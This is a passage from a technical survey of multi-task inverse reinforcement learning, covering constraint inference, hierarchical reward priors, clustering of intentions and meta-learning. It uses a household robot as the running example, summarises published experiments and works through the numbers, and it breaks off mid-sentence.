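The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Glazer and colleagues made up two standards of conduct: the gripper should move at a speed of 0.8, and the motor commands should have a total size of 3. Neither standard depends on the task, so both ought to transfer easily. Simulated experts that met the standards supplied the demonstrations.

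The imitating agent learned the right speed from 60,000 recordings of a single task, reaching round a wall. The researchers then used the learned reward to train a new agent on the same task with the same target. The new agent completed the task every time but did not learn the right speed. The learned common-sense reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. McKinney and colleagues had found the same kind of failure in rewards learned from comparisons.

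Next, Glazer and colleagues varied the target within one job, for instance by moving the drawer, and used 10,000 recordings for each of five targets. New agents then reached between 82 and 93 per cent of the desired speed on unseen targets. They used fewer recordings in total than before, so the improvement must have come from the variety of targets. But in other jobs, the new agents reached only 20 to 50 per cent of the desired speed. An agent trained on the task reward alone reached about 40 per cent in a later test, so the learned reward seems to have had almost no effect outside the job it was learned from.

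Finally, they learned the common-sense reward from six jobs with five targets each, and trained new agents on a seventh job.

| Reward used for the unseen job | Speed (aim 0.8) | Jobs done | Command size (aim 3) | Jobs done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward + true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward + learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Task reward alone | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
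| Whole reward learned without a split | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

On the unseen job, the learned common-sense reward correlated with the true one at 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. The method in the bottom row did worst even though it had seen demonstrations of the test job. Glazer and colleagues take this as evidence for splitting the reward, but that method also wasn't given the known task reward, which may explain part of the gap.

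In this test, which the 2018 study of exercises lacked, a shared part inferred from some tasks clearly improved behaviour in a different task. But the experts were simulated, each standard can be written in one line of mathematics, and the last experiment appears to have used about 300,000 recordings. Handling fragile things with care is much harder to define, and nobody would demonstrate it that many times.

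### Learning what is forbidden

Some rules of conduct are prohibitions, which *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats as constraints. In the paper's example, a friend who makes toast or washes up in someone's kitchen knows not to break the plates. A robot maximises the task reward, but only among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit, often zero. The robot has to infer the cost function, which is the same in every task.

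If a demonstrator passed up a plan that would have earned more task reward, that plan probably contains something forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this idea to several tasks with known goals. Its method generates plans that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones and treats them as unsafe. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) also starts from a known reward. Its algorithm adds constraints step by step, choosing those that best explain the observed behaviour.

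With only one task, this kind of inference tends to forbid whatever the demonstrator did not do. Suppose the kitchen floor has 20 squares, and the robot must keep off 2 of them because the woman works there. Making tea takes the robot across 6 squares, so a constraint that forbids the other 14 fits the recordings perfectly. Under the usual model of choice, it fits better than the true constraint. That model gives some probability to every permitted route, so forbidding routes the demonstrator never took makes the recorded ones more probable. The laundry then takes the robot across 5 new squares and setting the table across 4 more, which leaves 5 forbidden. Three of these are harmless squares that no task has crossed.

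Kim and colleagues search for a constraint that fits all the tasks together:

1. Take a candidate constraint and train, for each task, the policy that earns the most task reward while obeying it.
2. Find the constraint that penalises these policies most heavily, over all tasks, while still permitting the demonstrations.
3. Repeat with the new constraint.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot crossing a maze, with ten combinations of start and goal. The robot could walk through the walls, so it had to infer where they were from the demonstrations. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them also failed, presumably because most of the ten constraints forbade any given corridor. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together came close to the real walls,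 and the resulting policies matched the experts in reward and safety.

Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more tasks. The proof by Kim and colleagues requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 500 for a house with 100 states and 5 actions. The constraint must also restrict the expert in every one of these tasks. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification unnecessarily ambitious and offer a weaker guarantee. If old and new tasks come from the same distribution, a robot that learns a constraint from enough tasks will be, on average, nearly as safe and as successful as the expert. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But good average performance does not ensure safety in an unusual task, where a household accident seems most likely.

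### When nobody states the goals

Kim and colleagues assume that the robot knows the reward for each task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method needs only a list of features and a set of demonstrations that are all safe.

Suppose the woman's shoulder can take only a limited amount of strain in a day. On one safe day she made 1 high reach and carried shopping for 40 minutes. On another she made 3 high reaches and carried shopping for 20 minutes. If strain is a weighted sum of high reaches and carrying time, then a day with 2 high reaches and 30 minutes of carrying must also be safe, because its strain is the average of the strain on the two safe days. The robot can conclude this without knowing the weights, the limit or what she was trying to do on either day.

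The same argument covers every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of those in the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues proved that all such policies are safe, and that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. More demonstrations can enlarge the set. It eventually contains the best safe policy for a new goal if the demonstrations are optimal for their own goals, those goals come from the same distribution as the new one, and rewards are weighted sums of the features. But if the true safe set has ten corners, the proof requires 459 demonstrations to reduce the chance of missing the best policy to 10 per cent, and the number of corners can grow steeply with the number of features.

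Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly in a new task. But in a driving simulator, a car using the method learned to drive straight across a junction safely after demonstrations of only left and right turns, though it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. If the optimiser could not find a plan within the safe set, the car stopped before the junction. Cars trained with ordinary IRL usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the goal.

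Recent methods are still too cautious. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers both the prohibitions that several people share and the preferences of each kind of person from anonymous recordings. The test used 20 recordings of two simulated walkers that had to stay out of the water. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also forbade dry squares that neither walker had visited.

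### Prohibitions and penalties

The woman in the running example would reach up to save 4 minutes but not to save 2. A ban on reaching cannot represent this preference, because it would make her wait for the robot even if that took an hour. Glazer and colleagues make the same point about energy, which a robot should not waste but has to use. They describe a strict constraint as a reward of minus infinity for whatever is forbidden and zero for everything else, so it cannot represent a small penalty that is sometimes worth accepting.

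A penalty can express minor drawbacks, but a large enough reward outweighs it. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A route through a forbidden place earns 2 and a safe route earns 1. A penalty of 1.5 explains why the expert takes the safe route, since 2 − 1.5 is 0.5. In a new task, the forbidden route earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. With the same penalty, the forbidden route is worth 1, so the robot takes it.

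Yue and colleagues found this failure in four small grid worlds when they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to values between 2 and 15 and made movement less reliable. Robots with a learned penalty entered forbidden squares, while those with a learned constraint avoided them. However, the constraint takes more data to learn, with a theoretical bound on the number of samples that is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. If the constraint allows a limited total cost instead of none, the safety guarantee no longer holds, although the constraint still transfers better than a penalty.

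A fixed penalty may not even explain the tasks the robot has already watched. Suppose a physiotherapist allows the woman two high reaches a day. On laundry days, her first reach would save 10 minutes, the second 6 and the third 3. She stops after two, which suggests that each reach is as bad as 3 to 6 minutes of waiting. On cooking days, the reaches would save 20, 15 and 12 minutes. She again stops after two, which suggests a penalty of 12 to 15 minutes, so no single penalty per reach fits both days. Lindner and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the robot knows every task reward. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the weight of the penalty vary by task.

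In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) proved that, within one task, inferring a constraint is often the same problem as inferring an extra reward term. Their simpler method did at least as well as an established constraint method, on average over five simulated environments. They point out that a robot can use the learned penalty as a constraint in a new task if it recalculates how heavily to weigh it there. The unsafe behaviour that Yue and colleagues describe therefore comes from carrying over a penalty of fixed size, and a designer can prevent it even after learning the rule by ordinary IRL.

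Learned constraints also depend on how quickly the demonstrator can move and stop. If a robot carries a hot pan towards the woman too fast to brake in time, a collision becomes inevitable before it happens. A careful demonstrator never gets into that situation, so the recordings do not show whether the rule forbids only the collision or also approaching too fast to stop. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that an ideal learner forbids every state from which failure is inevitable for the demonstrator. In tests with about 200 driving tasks, the forbidden zone around an obstacle was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one.

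A constraint learned from a slow demonstrator therefore makes a quick robot too cautious. More tasks would not correct this if the same slow demonstrator performed them all. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several demonstrators who differ in agility, and forbidding only what every constraint forbids, but they have not tested this.

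## Treating the rewards of related tasks as draws from one distribution

A prohibition or a shared penalty is the same in every task, but many preferences vary a little from one task to the next. The woman may mind reaching up to lift down a heavy pan more than she minds reaching up to hang a shirt. A hierarchical model can represent this variation by giving each task its own reward and treating all the rewards as draws from one distribution. The robot learns both the rewards and the distribution.

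### How much a new task borrows from the others

Suppose that a high reach costs her 3 minutes on average across her tasks, meaning that she would wait 3 extra minutes to avoid it, and that this cost has a standard deviation of 1. In a new task, watering the hanging plants, one noisy observation puts the cost at 5 minutes. Such observations have a standard deviation of 2 around the true cost. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average:

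estimate = w × ȳ + (1 − w) × m, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation across tasks, ȳ is the average of n observations in the new task, and σ is the standard deviation of one observation. With one observation of 5 minutes, w = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 minutes. After 20 observations that average 5 minutes, w is 0.83 and the estimate is 4.67 minutes. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the common mean.

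The two fall-backs are extreme cases of shrinkage. If τ is 0, the tasks do not differ, and the robot uses the same cost everywhere, as with a pooled reward. If τ is very large, w is close to 1 and the other tasks have almost no influence, as in single-task inference. For any τ in between, shrinkage has a lower average error than either. After one observation, its average squared error is 0.8, compared with 4 for the observation alone and 1 for always answering 3. After 20 observations, the errors are 0.17, 0.2 and 1, so nearly all the benefit over single-task inference comes early in a new task.

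The robot also has to learn m and τ. Say it has 20 observations from each of five chores, with averages of 4.6, 3.4, 3.0, 2.2 and 1.8 minutes. These averages have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.2. Noise accounts for σ²/20 = 0.2 of that variance, which leaves an estimate of τ² = 1. But five chores are too few to estimate τ precisely, and its true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3. More recordings of the same chores would barely narrow this range, so the robot needs to observe more chores. If it has watched only one, the designer has to supply τ.

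### Inferring the distribution and the rewards together

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf built a full Bayesian model of this kind in 2011. It starts from a hyperprior, which gives a probability to each possible distribution of rewards. In one version, a reward function is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each state, that sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards. Otherwise, doubling every reward and halving the person's reliability α would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The lists come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine which states are valuable in most tasks and how much the tasks differ.

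The simplest algorithm guesses at random and keeps score:

1. Draw a candidate distribution from the hyperprior.
2. From this distribution, draw a reward for every task. Draw a reliability for every task too, and compute the policies that follow.
3. Calculate how probable these policies make the recordings from all the tasks together.
4. Repeat many times, then average the guesses for each task, giving more weight to those that made the recordings more probable.

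The weight depends on all the recordings, so a distribution that explains the laundry and ironing well also has more influence on the estimate for cooking. But most random guesses fit badly, so the algorithm becomes very inefficient when the recordings are long.

The other version replaces the exponential choice formula with a prior on how close to optimal the person is. The robot first infers her policy from the recordings without considering rewards, then works out how much value that policy would lose under each candidate reward. Suppose the losses are 0, 1 and 3 for three candidates, and the prior on her largest possible loss is exponential with a mean of 1. This limit is below 1 with probability 0.63, in which case only the first candidate is possible. It is between 1 and 3 with probability 0.32, which is split equally between the first two candidates, and above 3 with probability 0.05,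 which is split equally among all three. The first candidate ends up with 81 per cent of the probability, the second with 18 and the third with less than 2. The old ambiguity remains, because if the candidates include a reward that is equal in all states, no other candidate can get a higher probability.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the choice-formula version in small simulated environments. In one test, with one 50-step recording from each task, the hierarchical model did better than a model that assumed a single reward for all the tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. However, they had drawn the true rewards from the same kind of distribution that the hierarchical model assumes. The method is also slow, because the robot must solve a planning problem for every task each time it makes a guess.

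### Pulling each task towards the average

A much cheaper method, which came up earlier, replaces the sampling with a penalty on weights far from the average. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit the reward weights θᵢ of task i by maximising

log P(recordings of task i | θᵢ) − (λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the average of the weights across tasks. This is equivalent to assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/λ, so λ does the job of 1/τ² in the example of the hanging plants. Each training step increases the weights of features that are more common in the recordings than in the current policy's behaviour and decreases the weights of those that are less common. It also pulls every weight towards the average. The method learns the mean of the distribution but not its spread, because the designer chooses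 λ.

This method learned a task from one demonstration in a 9 by 9 grid world with three tasks. Dirt, grass and lava each kept the same value across tasks, but one task rewarded silver, another gold, and the third both. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations from each of two tasks and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. One demonstration of the remaining task was enough for a nearly optimal policy only in the best of five runs, but two were enough in all five. Single-task inference needed at least 50 in its best run, and in several runs its total reward was still negative after 100. This large reduction depends on the 2,000 demonstrations from the other tasks.

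The pooled reward did well only in the task that rewarded both metals, where heading for either one is nearly optimal. In the other two tasks, it never produced a positive total. Every method failed in the gold task and in the silver task when it had no demonstrations from that task. The average of the other tasks' rewards was therefore a good starting point for learning, but a poor guess without demonstrations from the new task.

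Of the three values of λ that Gleave and Habryka tried, 0.1 worked best. With λ = 0.01, the results varied a great deal when there were few demonstrations. They also varied with λ = 1, probably because the penalty pulled the weights too strongly towards those of the other tasks. A single λ treats all preferences alike, but lava was equally bad in every task while the value of gold changed. A model that learned a separate spread for each weight could keep the lava weight nearly constant across tasks and let the gold weight vary.

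For larger problems, Gleave and Habryka replaced the weights with neural networks. Two networks with similar parameters can assign very different rewards, so a penalty on the parameters no longer makes sense. Instead, they trained a shared starting point that a few demonstrations could adapt to each task, an approach that others have since developed much further. They tested it on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each hill. Reaching one flag earned 100 points and reaching the other lost 100. When the winning flag was always on the same side, the method worked, but so did ordinary adversarial IRL on one task. When the winning flag changed sides at random, adversarial IRL could not reliably solve even a single task after 100 demonstrations, and the multi-task version built on it failed too. Gleave and Habryka suspect that adversarial training works poorly when the expert sometimes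 drives left and sometimes right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether sharing information across tasks helps.

### A baseline reward for one person

*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) uses a similar penalty to learn the rewards of one person who does several tasks, as in the household example. The grid tasks, by contrast, could have belonged to three different people. The paper assumes that a person brings the same baseline reward to every task and changes it as little as the task requires. The robot infers the baseline and the changes together, so nobody has to state the goal of each task, as they would with repeated IRL.

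Tasks often differ from the baseline in only a few states, such as the one where the laundry is finished. A squared penalty suits such tasks poorly because it penalizes one large change more than many small ones. One change of 10 incurs a penalty of ½ × 10² = 50, while ten changes of 1 incur 5 in total, so the method tends to spread a goal's reward over many states. The Huber penalty is squared for differences up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that, so the same changes incur 9.5 and 5. Li and Burdick compared penalties in a simulation where an agent crossed hilly ground to as many as 16 destinations. Sharing a baseline made the learned rewards match the true ones more closely, and the Huber penalty worked best on average.

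They also applied the method to six patients with spinal cord injuries, who sat on a force sensor and leaned in the directions a physician called out. The correlation between the inferred reward and the ideal one for the instructed direction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. Li and Burdick think the differences reflect how well each patient could follow each instruction. But the method may have inferred the wrong rewards, and they did not report what it would have inferred without sharing.

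### When tasks fall into kinds

A single normal distribution works badly if one task differs greatly from the rest. In the prescribed stretches, the woman values each arm raise as much as 2 minutes saved, so the penalty for a high reach is −2. Adding this task to the five chores lowers the mean from 3 to 2.2 and raises τ² from 1 to about 4.9. After one observation in a new chore, w is 0.55 instead of 0.2, so the robot relies much less on what it learned from the other chores.

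Clustering avoids this by giving each kind of task its own reward. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). It works even if nobody has recorded which kind of task each recording belongs to:

1. Start with K random reward functions, one for each cluster.
2. For each recording, calculate the probability that it belongs to each cluster. This depends on how well the cluster's reward explains it and on how common the cluster is.
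3. Refit each reward function to all the recordings, counting each one in proportion to its probability of belonging to that cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

For example, suppose a recording has probability 0.02 under the reward for chores and 0.08 under the reward for stretches, and that 70 per cent of recordings are of chores and the rest are of stretches. Then the probability that this recording is of a stretch is (0.3 × 0.08) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08) = 0.024 / 0.038 ≈ 0.63.

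When the robot sees a new task, it makes the same calculation and then acts on the average of the clusters' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. In this example, the average penalty for a reach is 0.37 × 3 − 0.63 × 2, or about −0.15 minutes. This average is reasonable for a single decision under uncertainty, even though it is wrong for both kinds of task. The robot also uses an average of the old rewards for a task that belongs to no cluster. If the woman's penalty for reaching from a ladder is 8 minutes, the robot will underestimate it, because no weighted average of 3 and −2 can exceed 3.

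Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested clustering in a driving simulator, where one person drove in four styles, such as avoiding every collision or hitting every car. On a new recording in one of these styles, clustering did better than either learning from that recording alone or pooling all the data. Woodworth and colleagues argued against those two alternatives seven years later.

### How many kinds there are

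EM requires choosing K, the number of clusters, in advance, but setting it too high can be harmless. In a small grid with two true intentions, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set K to five and got two distinct policies; the other three clusters duplicated them. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) applies this idea by starting with a large K and merging reward functions that lead to similar behaviour.

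*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) lets the number of clusters vary during learning. It uses a Dirichlet process, in which the prior probability that a recording joins a cluster is proportional to the number of recordings already there, and the prior probability that it starts a new cluster is proportional to a constant c. With seven recordings of chores, three of stretches and c = 1, the next recording is a chore with probability 7/11, a stretch with probability 3/11 and something new with probability 1/11. Clusters appear and disappear as the algorithm repeatedly proposes moving a recording to another cluster and accepts or rejects the move according to how well the new reward explains the recording.

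This gives the robot a better way to handle a task that belongs to no cluster. The robot fits a reward to the new recording alone and adds it as a candidate. Suppose the recording has probability 0.001 under each of the two old rewards and 0.05 under the new one. Multiplying by the weights 7, 3 and 1 gives 0.007, 0.003 and 0.05, so the probability that the task is new is 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83, and the robot relies mostly on the new reward. For a new kind of task, this is in effect single-task inference.

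Choi and Kim compared the methods on three simulated drivers with different styles, using three recordings of each. The losses below measure how much worse a policy based on the learned reward performs than the driver's own best policy.

| Method | Loss on the original recordings | Loss on a new recording | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each recording | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
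| EM with at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| EM with at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of clusters, because it got stuck in poor solutions that mixed up the drivers. The Dirichlet process improved on learning separate rewards by about a third on the original recordings and a fifth on new ones. In another test, on a small grid, neither clustering method beat separate rewards until there were enough recordings to tell the clusters apart.

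Gleave and Habryka point out a more basic limitation of both methods. Each splits the problem into several single-task problems, so nothing the robot learns in one cluster helps in another. If the woman's gardening forms a third cluster, the robot has to learn about her shoulder again.

### Two ways to sort onions

Workers at a vegetable farm switched between two ways of sorting onions: picking up and inspecting each one, or rolling several at once to look for blemishes, which is faster but less accurate. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, designed a method to infer a reward for each technique. It groups recordings into clusters and penalises the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is 0.69 for two equal clusters and 1.39 for four, so it favours few clusters. Every recording must belong to exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them. In simulation,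 the method found two clusters in most runs and one in a few.

In a later version, *Min-Max Entropy Inverse RL of Multiple Tasks*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee trained a real robot arm on videos of people sorting and tested it on 24 onions, half of them blemished. With the careful technique, the expert put 7 blemished onions and no good ones in the bin. The robot put in 7 blemished and 1 good, compared with 7 and 3 when it used rewards from Choi and Kim's method. With the rolling technique, both methods matched the expert exactly, so the new method's advantage on the real robot was two fewer good onions in the bin. It was slower than Choi and Kim's method, taking 49 seconds for 96 recordings compared with 12, but faster than EM, which took 265.

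### More tasks and more complex rewards

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to learn the rewards of an unknown number of clusters. A shared base network turns a description of the state into features, and a separate network for each cluster turns those features into a reward. Recordings in one cluster therefore help train the features used by the others, which partly addresses Gleave and Habryka's criticism. Because standard sampling methods converge slowly with so many parameters, the algorithm instead assigns each recording to a single cluster by a random draw, updates the networks and repeats. It still requires a known model of the environment's dynamics. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found in *LiMIIRL* that grouping the recordings by their features before running EM helps EM avoid poor solutions.

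Tran and colleagues represent each reward as a mixture of shared patterns, in different proportions, instead of assigning it to a discrete cluster. The slowest part of the calculation then runs once for each pattern instead of once for each reward. Doubling the number of rewards increased the computing time by about 16 per cent, and with 128 rewards the method was up to 13 times faster than fitting each one separately. This speed matters for a company with many customers, but a household robot may only ever encounter 20 chores, so its main difficulty is having too few tasks to learn the distribution from.

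## Training a model to infer new rewards from few examples

A single household doesn't provide enough tasks, so engineers can train the robot's reward model on hundreds of simulated jobs before it enters the woman's kitchen. The model then needs only a few examples of each new job. This approach is called meta-learning. In each round of training, the model infers the reward for a task from a few examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to do better on later tasks. The trained model works much like a hierarchical prior that nobody specified explicitly.

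### A starting point that adapts quickly

Gleave and Habryka made an early attempt at this with a shared starting point for neural networks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues developed the idea for the case where a network computes rewards from images, in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Let θ be the network's starting parameters, and let the loss Lᵢ measure how badly a reward explains the demonstrations of task i. Training uses two nested loops.

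The inner loop adapts the parameters to one task, using a few of its demonstrations:

φᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ), on a few demonstrations of task i

The outer loop then checks the adapted parameters φᵢ against other demonstrations of the same task, and changes the starting point so that they would have done better:

θ ← θ − β ∇ [ L₁(φ₁) + L₂(φ₂) + … ], on the other demonstrations

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α and β set the size of the steps. The outer loop takes the gradient with respect to θ, so it includes the effect of the starting point on the inner step. On a new task, the robot runs only the inner loop. Xu and colleagues trained with few inner steps but found that up to 20 steps helped on a new task.

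In the hanging plants example, the cost of a high reach averaged 3 minutes across the woman's tasks, and one observation in the new task put it at 5. With a loss of ½(θ − 5)², a starting point of 3 and α = 0.2, one inner step gives 3 − 0.2 × (3 − 5) = 3.4 minutes, the same estimate as the hierarchical model. A second step gives 3.72, and after 20 steps the estimate is 4.98. Taking few steps therefore keeps the estimate near the starting point, as a narrow prior would. Xu and colleagues point out that the match with a normal prior is exact for a quadratic loss like this one, but only rough for deep networks.

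In this example, the best starting point is the average over tasks, but in a network it may not be. Suppose a tiny network computes the value of an arm raise as u × v, and the true value is +2 in the stretches and −2 in the chores. The best single answer is 0, which the network gives at both u = 0, v = 0 and u = 0, v = 1. From the first point, gradient steps change nothing, because changing either number alone leaves the product at 0. From the second, one step with α = 0.5 moves the answer to +1 in the stretches and −1 in the chores. Both points give the same error on the pooled data, so ordinary training does not favor either, but the outer loop favors the second because it can adapt to each task.

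Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulated landscape, where an agent had to reach one object while avoiding two others and preferred dirt to grass. The learner saw demonstrations in one layout and had to produce a reward that worked after the objects moved. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the meta-trained starting point did much better than training from scratch, but training from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. The meta-trained starting point also did better than the alternatives when the objects were new.

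Their harder test used first-person views of simulated houses. The agent either walked to a target or carried an object from one place to another. The learner trained on 1,004 of the 1,413 tasks and had five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the best policy for the learned reward succeeded.

| Starting point | Carrying, familiar houses | Walking, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Walking, new houses |
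|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| Random (from scratch) | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Trained on all tasks pooled | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Meta-trained, without adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

Pooled training on the same earlier tasks as meta-training caused negative transfer, meaning the learner did worse than it would have from a random start. Walking left little room for improvement, partly because even a learner trained from scratch gets over 2,000 images of each house. The bottom row shows that the meta-trained starting point was of little use until it was trained on demonstrations of the new task. The method also requires known dynamics, because it solves a planning problem at every step.

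### Fewer questions for the person

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use the same two loops with preference comparisons. The loss is now the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the person's answers. Once the starting point is ready, the robot learns a new job by repeating three steps:

1. Ask the person to compare pairs of short recordings, mostly pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree.
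2. Reset the reward model to the meta-trained starting point and adapt it to all the answers so far.
3. Train the policy on the adapted reward, which produces new recordings to ask about.

The reset matters. A version that kept adjusting the latest parameters did worse, though generally still better than learning without earlier tasks.

Hejna and Sadigh trained their model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 25 variations. They used 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all, and a program answered them according to the true reward. They then tested the model on six new tasks, with between 200 comparisons for closing a window and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, this was a twentieth of the number PEBBLE had used to learn the reward from scratch. The meta-trained model reached a success rate near 100 per cent on almost all six tasks, while PEBBLE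 learned nothing useful from the same number of comparisons.

A person can answer this few questions. One experienced user taught the arm to close a window with 64 comparisons, while PEBBLE could not learn the task from the same number. The user also skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the meta-trained model. Its reward sent the arm towards the objects early on, so the user could compare a closed window with an open one, whereas PEBBLE's questions showed two arm positions that looked nearly the same. In a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 answers each, and the meta-trained model beat PEBBLE for all four. Its results declined when fewer than about 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

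The results were less impressive on a real arm. In two reaching tasks, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE, but Hejna and Sadigh had defined success as being within 2.5 centimetres. These policies had learned in simulation from a program's answers to preference questions.

Meta-learning can also be used without inferring a reward. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) use a person's comparisons to adapt a meta-trained policy directly, and choose questions that remain informative when some answers are wrong. The robot then has a policy but no inferred reward, and the policy may fail if someone moves the plates.

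### A network that describes the task

Instead of using gradient steps to turn examples into a reward, one can train a network that maps a demonstration τ to a short list of numbers m, called a task code. The reward r(s, a, m) then depends on the code as well as the state and action. In the kitchen, one code might come to mean that the plates belong on the table and another that they belong in the dishwasher. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) introduced PEMIRL, a method of this kind that builds on adversarial IRL and doesn't need demonstrations labeled by task.

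The danger is that training ignores the code and settles on one average reward for everything. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues reward the mutual information between code and behaviour:

I(m; τ) = E[ log p(m | τ) − log p(m) ]

The information measures how much the robot's behaviour reveals about the code. With two equally likely codes, it is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0 if the robot behaves the same way under both, because each code is still equally likely after seeing the behaviour. It is log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69 if the behaviour always reveals the code, and 0.49 if a guess from the behaviour is right 95 per cent of the time. The objective therefore favours rewards that make the robot act differently under different codes.

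Since p(m | τ) is unknown, the reading network stands in for it. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Read some demonstrations and infer their codes.
2. Let the imitating policy act with each code held fixed.
3. Improve the reading network's guesses of the codes from this behaviour, and change the reward so that the codes become easier to guess.
4. Update the reward and the imitating policy as in ordinary adversarial IRL.

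Yu and colleagues gave PEMIRL one demonstration of each new task in four simulated settings, including a maze and a robot arm pushing a mug. PEMIRL did far better than adversarial IRL without codes, but a method that used codes only to imitate did about as well as PEMIRL. The learned reward helped when the dynamics changed after the demonstration. In the maze, a barrier moved to the other side. In another setting, the four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs, as in the earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues. The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better.

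| | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| Imitation with task codes | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy trained on a reward without codes | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

A reward inferred from one demonstration could therefore train a new agent, even in a changed environment. But within each setting the tasks differed only in where the target was or which way to go, and the ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards. *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Seo, 2022) lets the code change during a task, so a robot can represent grasping and lifting as separate parts of one job.

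### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

PEMIRL still assumes that demonstrators roughly pursue their own reward. The woman might instead point at the top shelf, which achieves nothing by itself but shows what she wants. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the assumption by training on tasks whose rewards are already known. One network, f, turns a set of recordings into a task code. A second network, g, takes the code and a state and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average of

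( g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s) )²

over many tasks and states. The states need not appear in the recordings, so a recording of someone pointing can go with labelled states in which the plates have already reached the table.

The paper proves that this method is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in the training data who pointed at a top shelf wanted the plates from it, and 30 per cent wanted someone to dust it. Doing the right job earns a reward of 10, and doing the wrong one earns 0. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward, which is 7 for fetching the plates and 3 for dusting, so the robot fetches the plates. It will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, but no other choice does better on average with the same information. The average rewards are enough to choose the best plan because a plan's value is a sum of rewards, so the plan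 that is best for the average reward also has the best average value.

"Asymptotically" means that the result holds as the number of training tasks grows without limit. It also assumes that:

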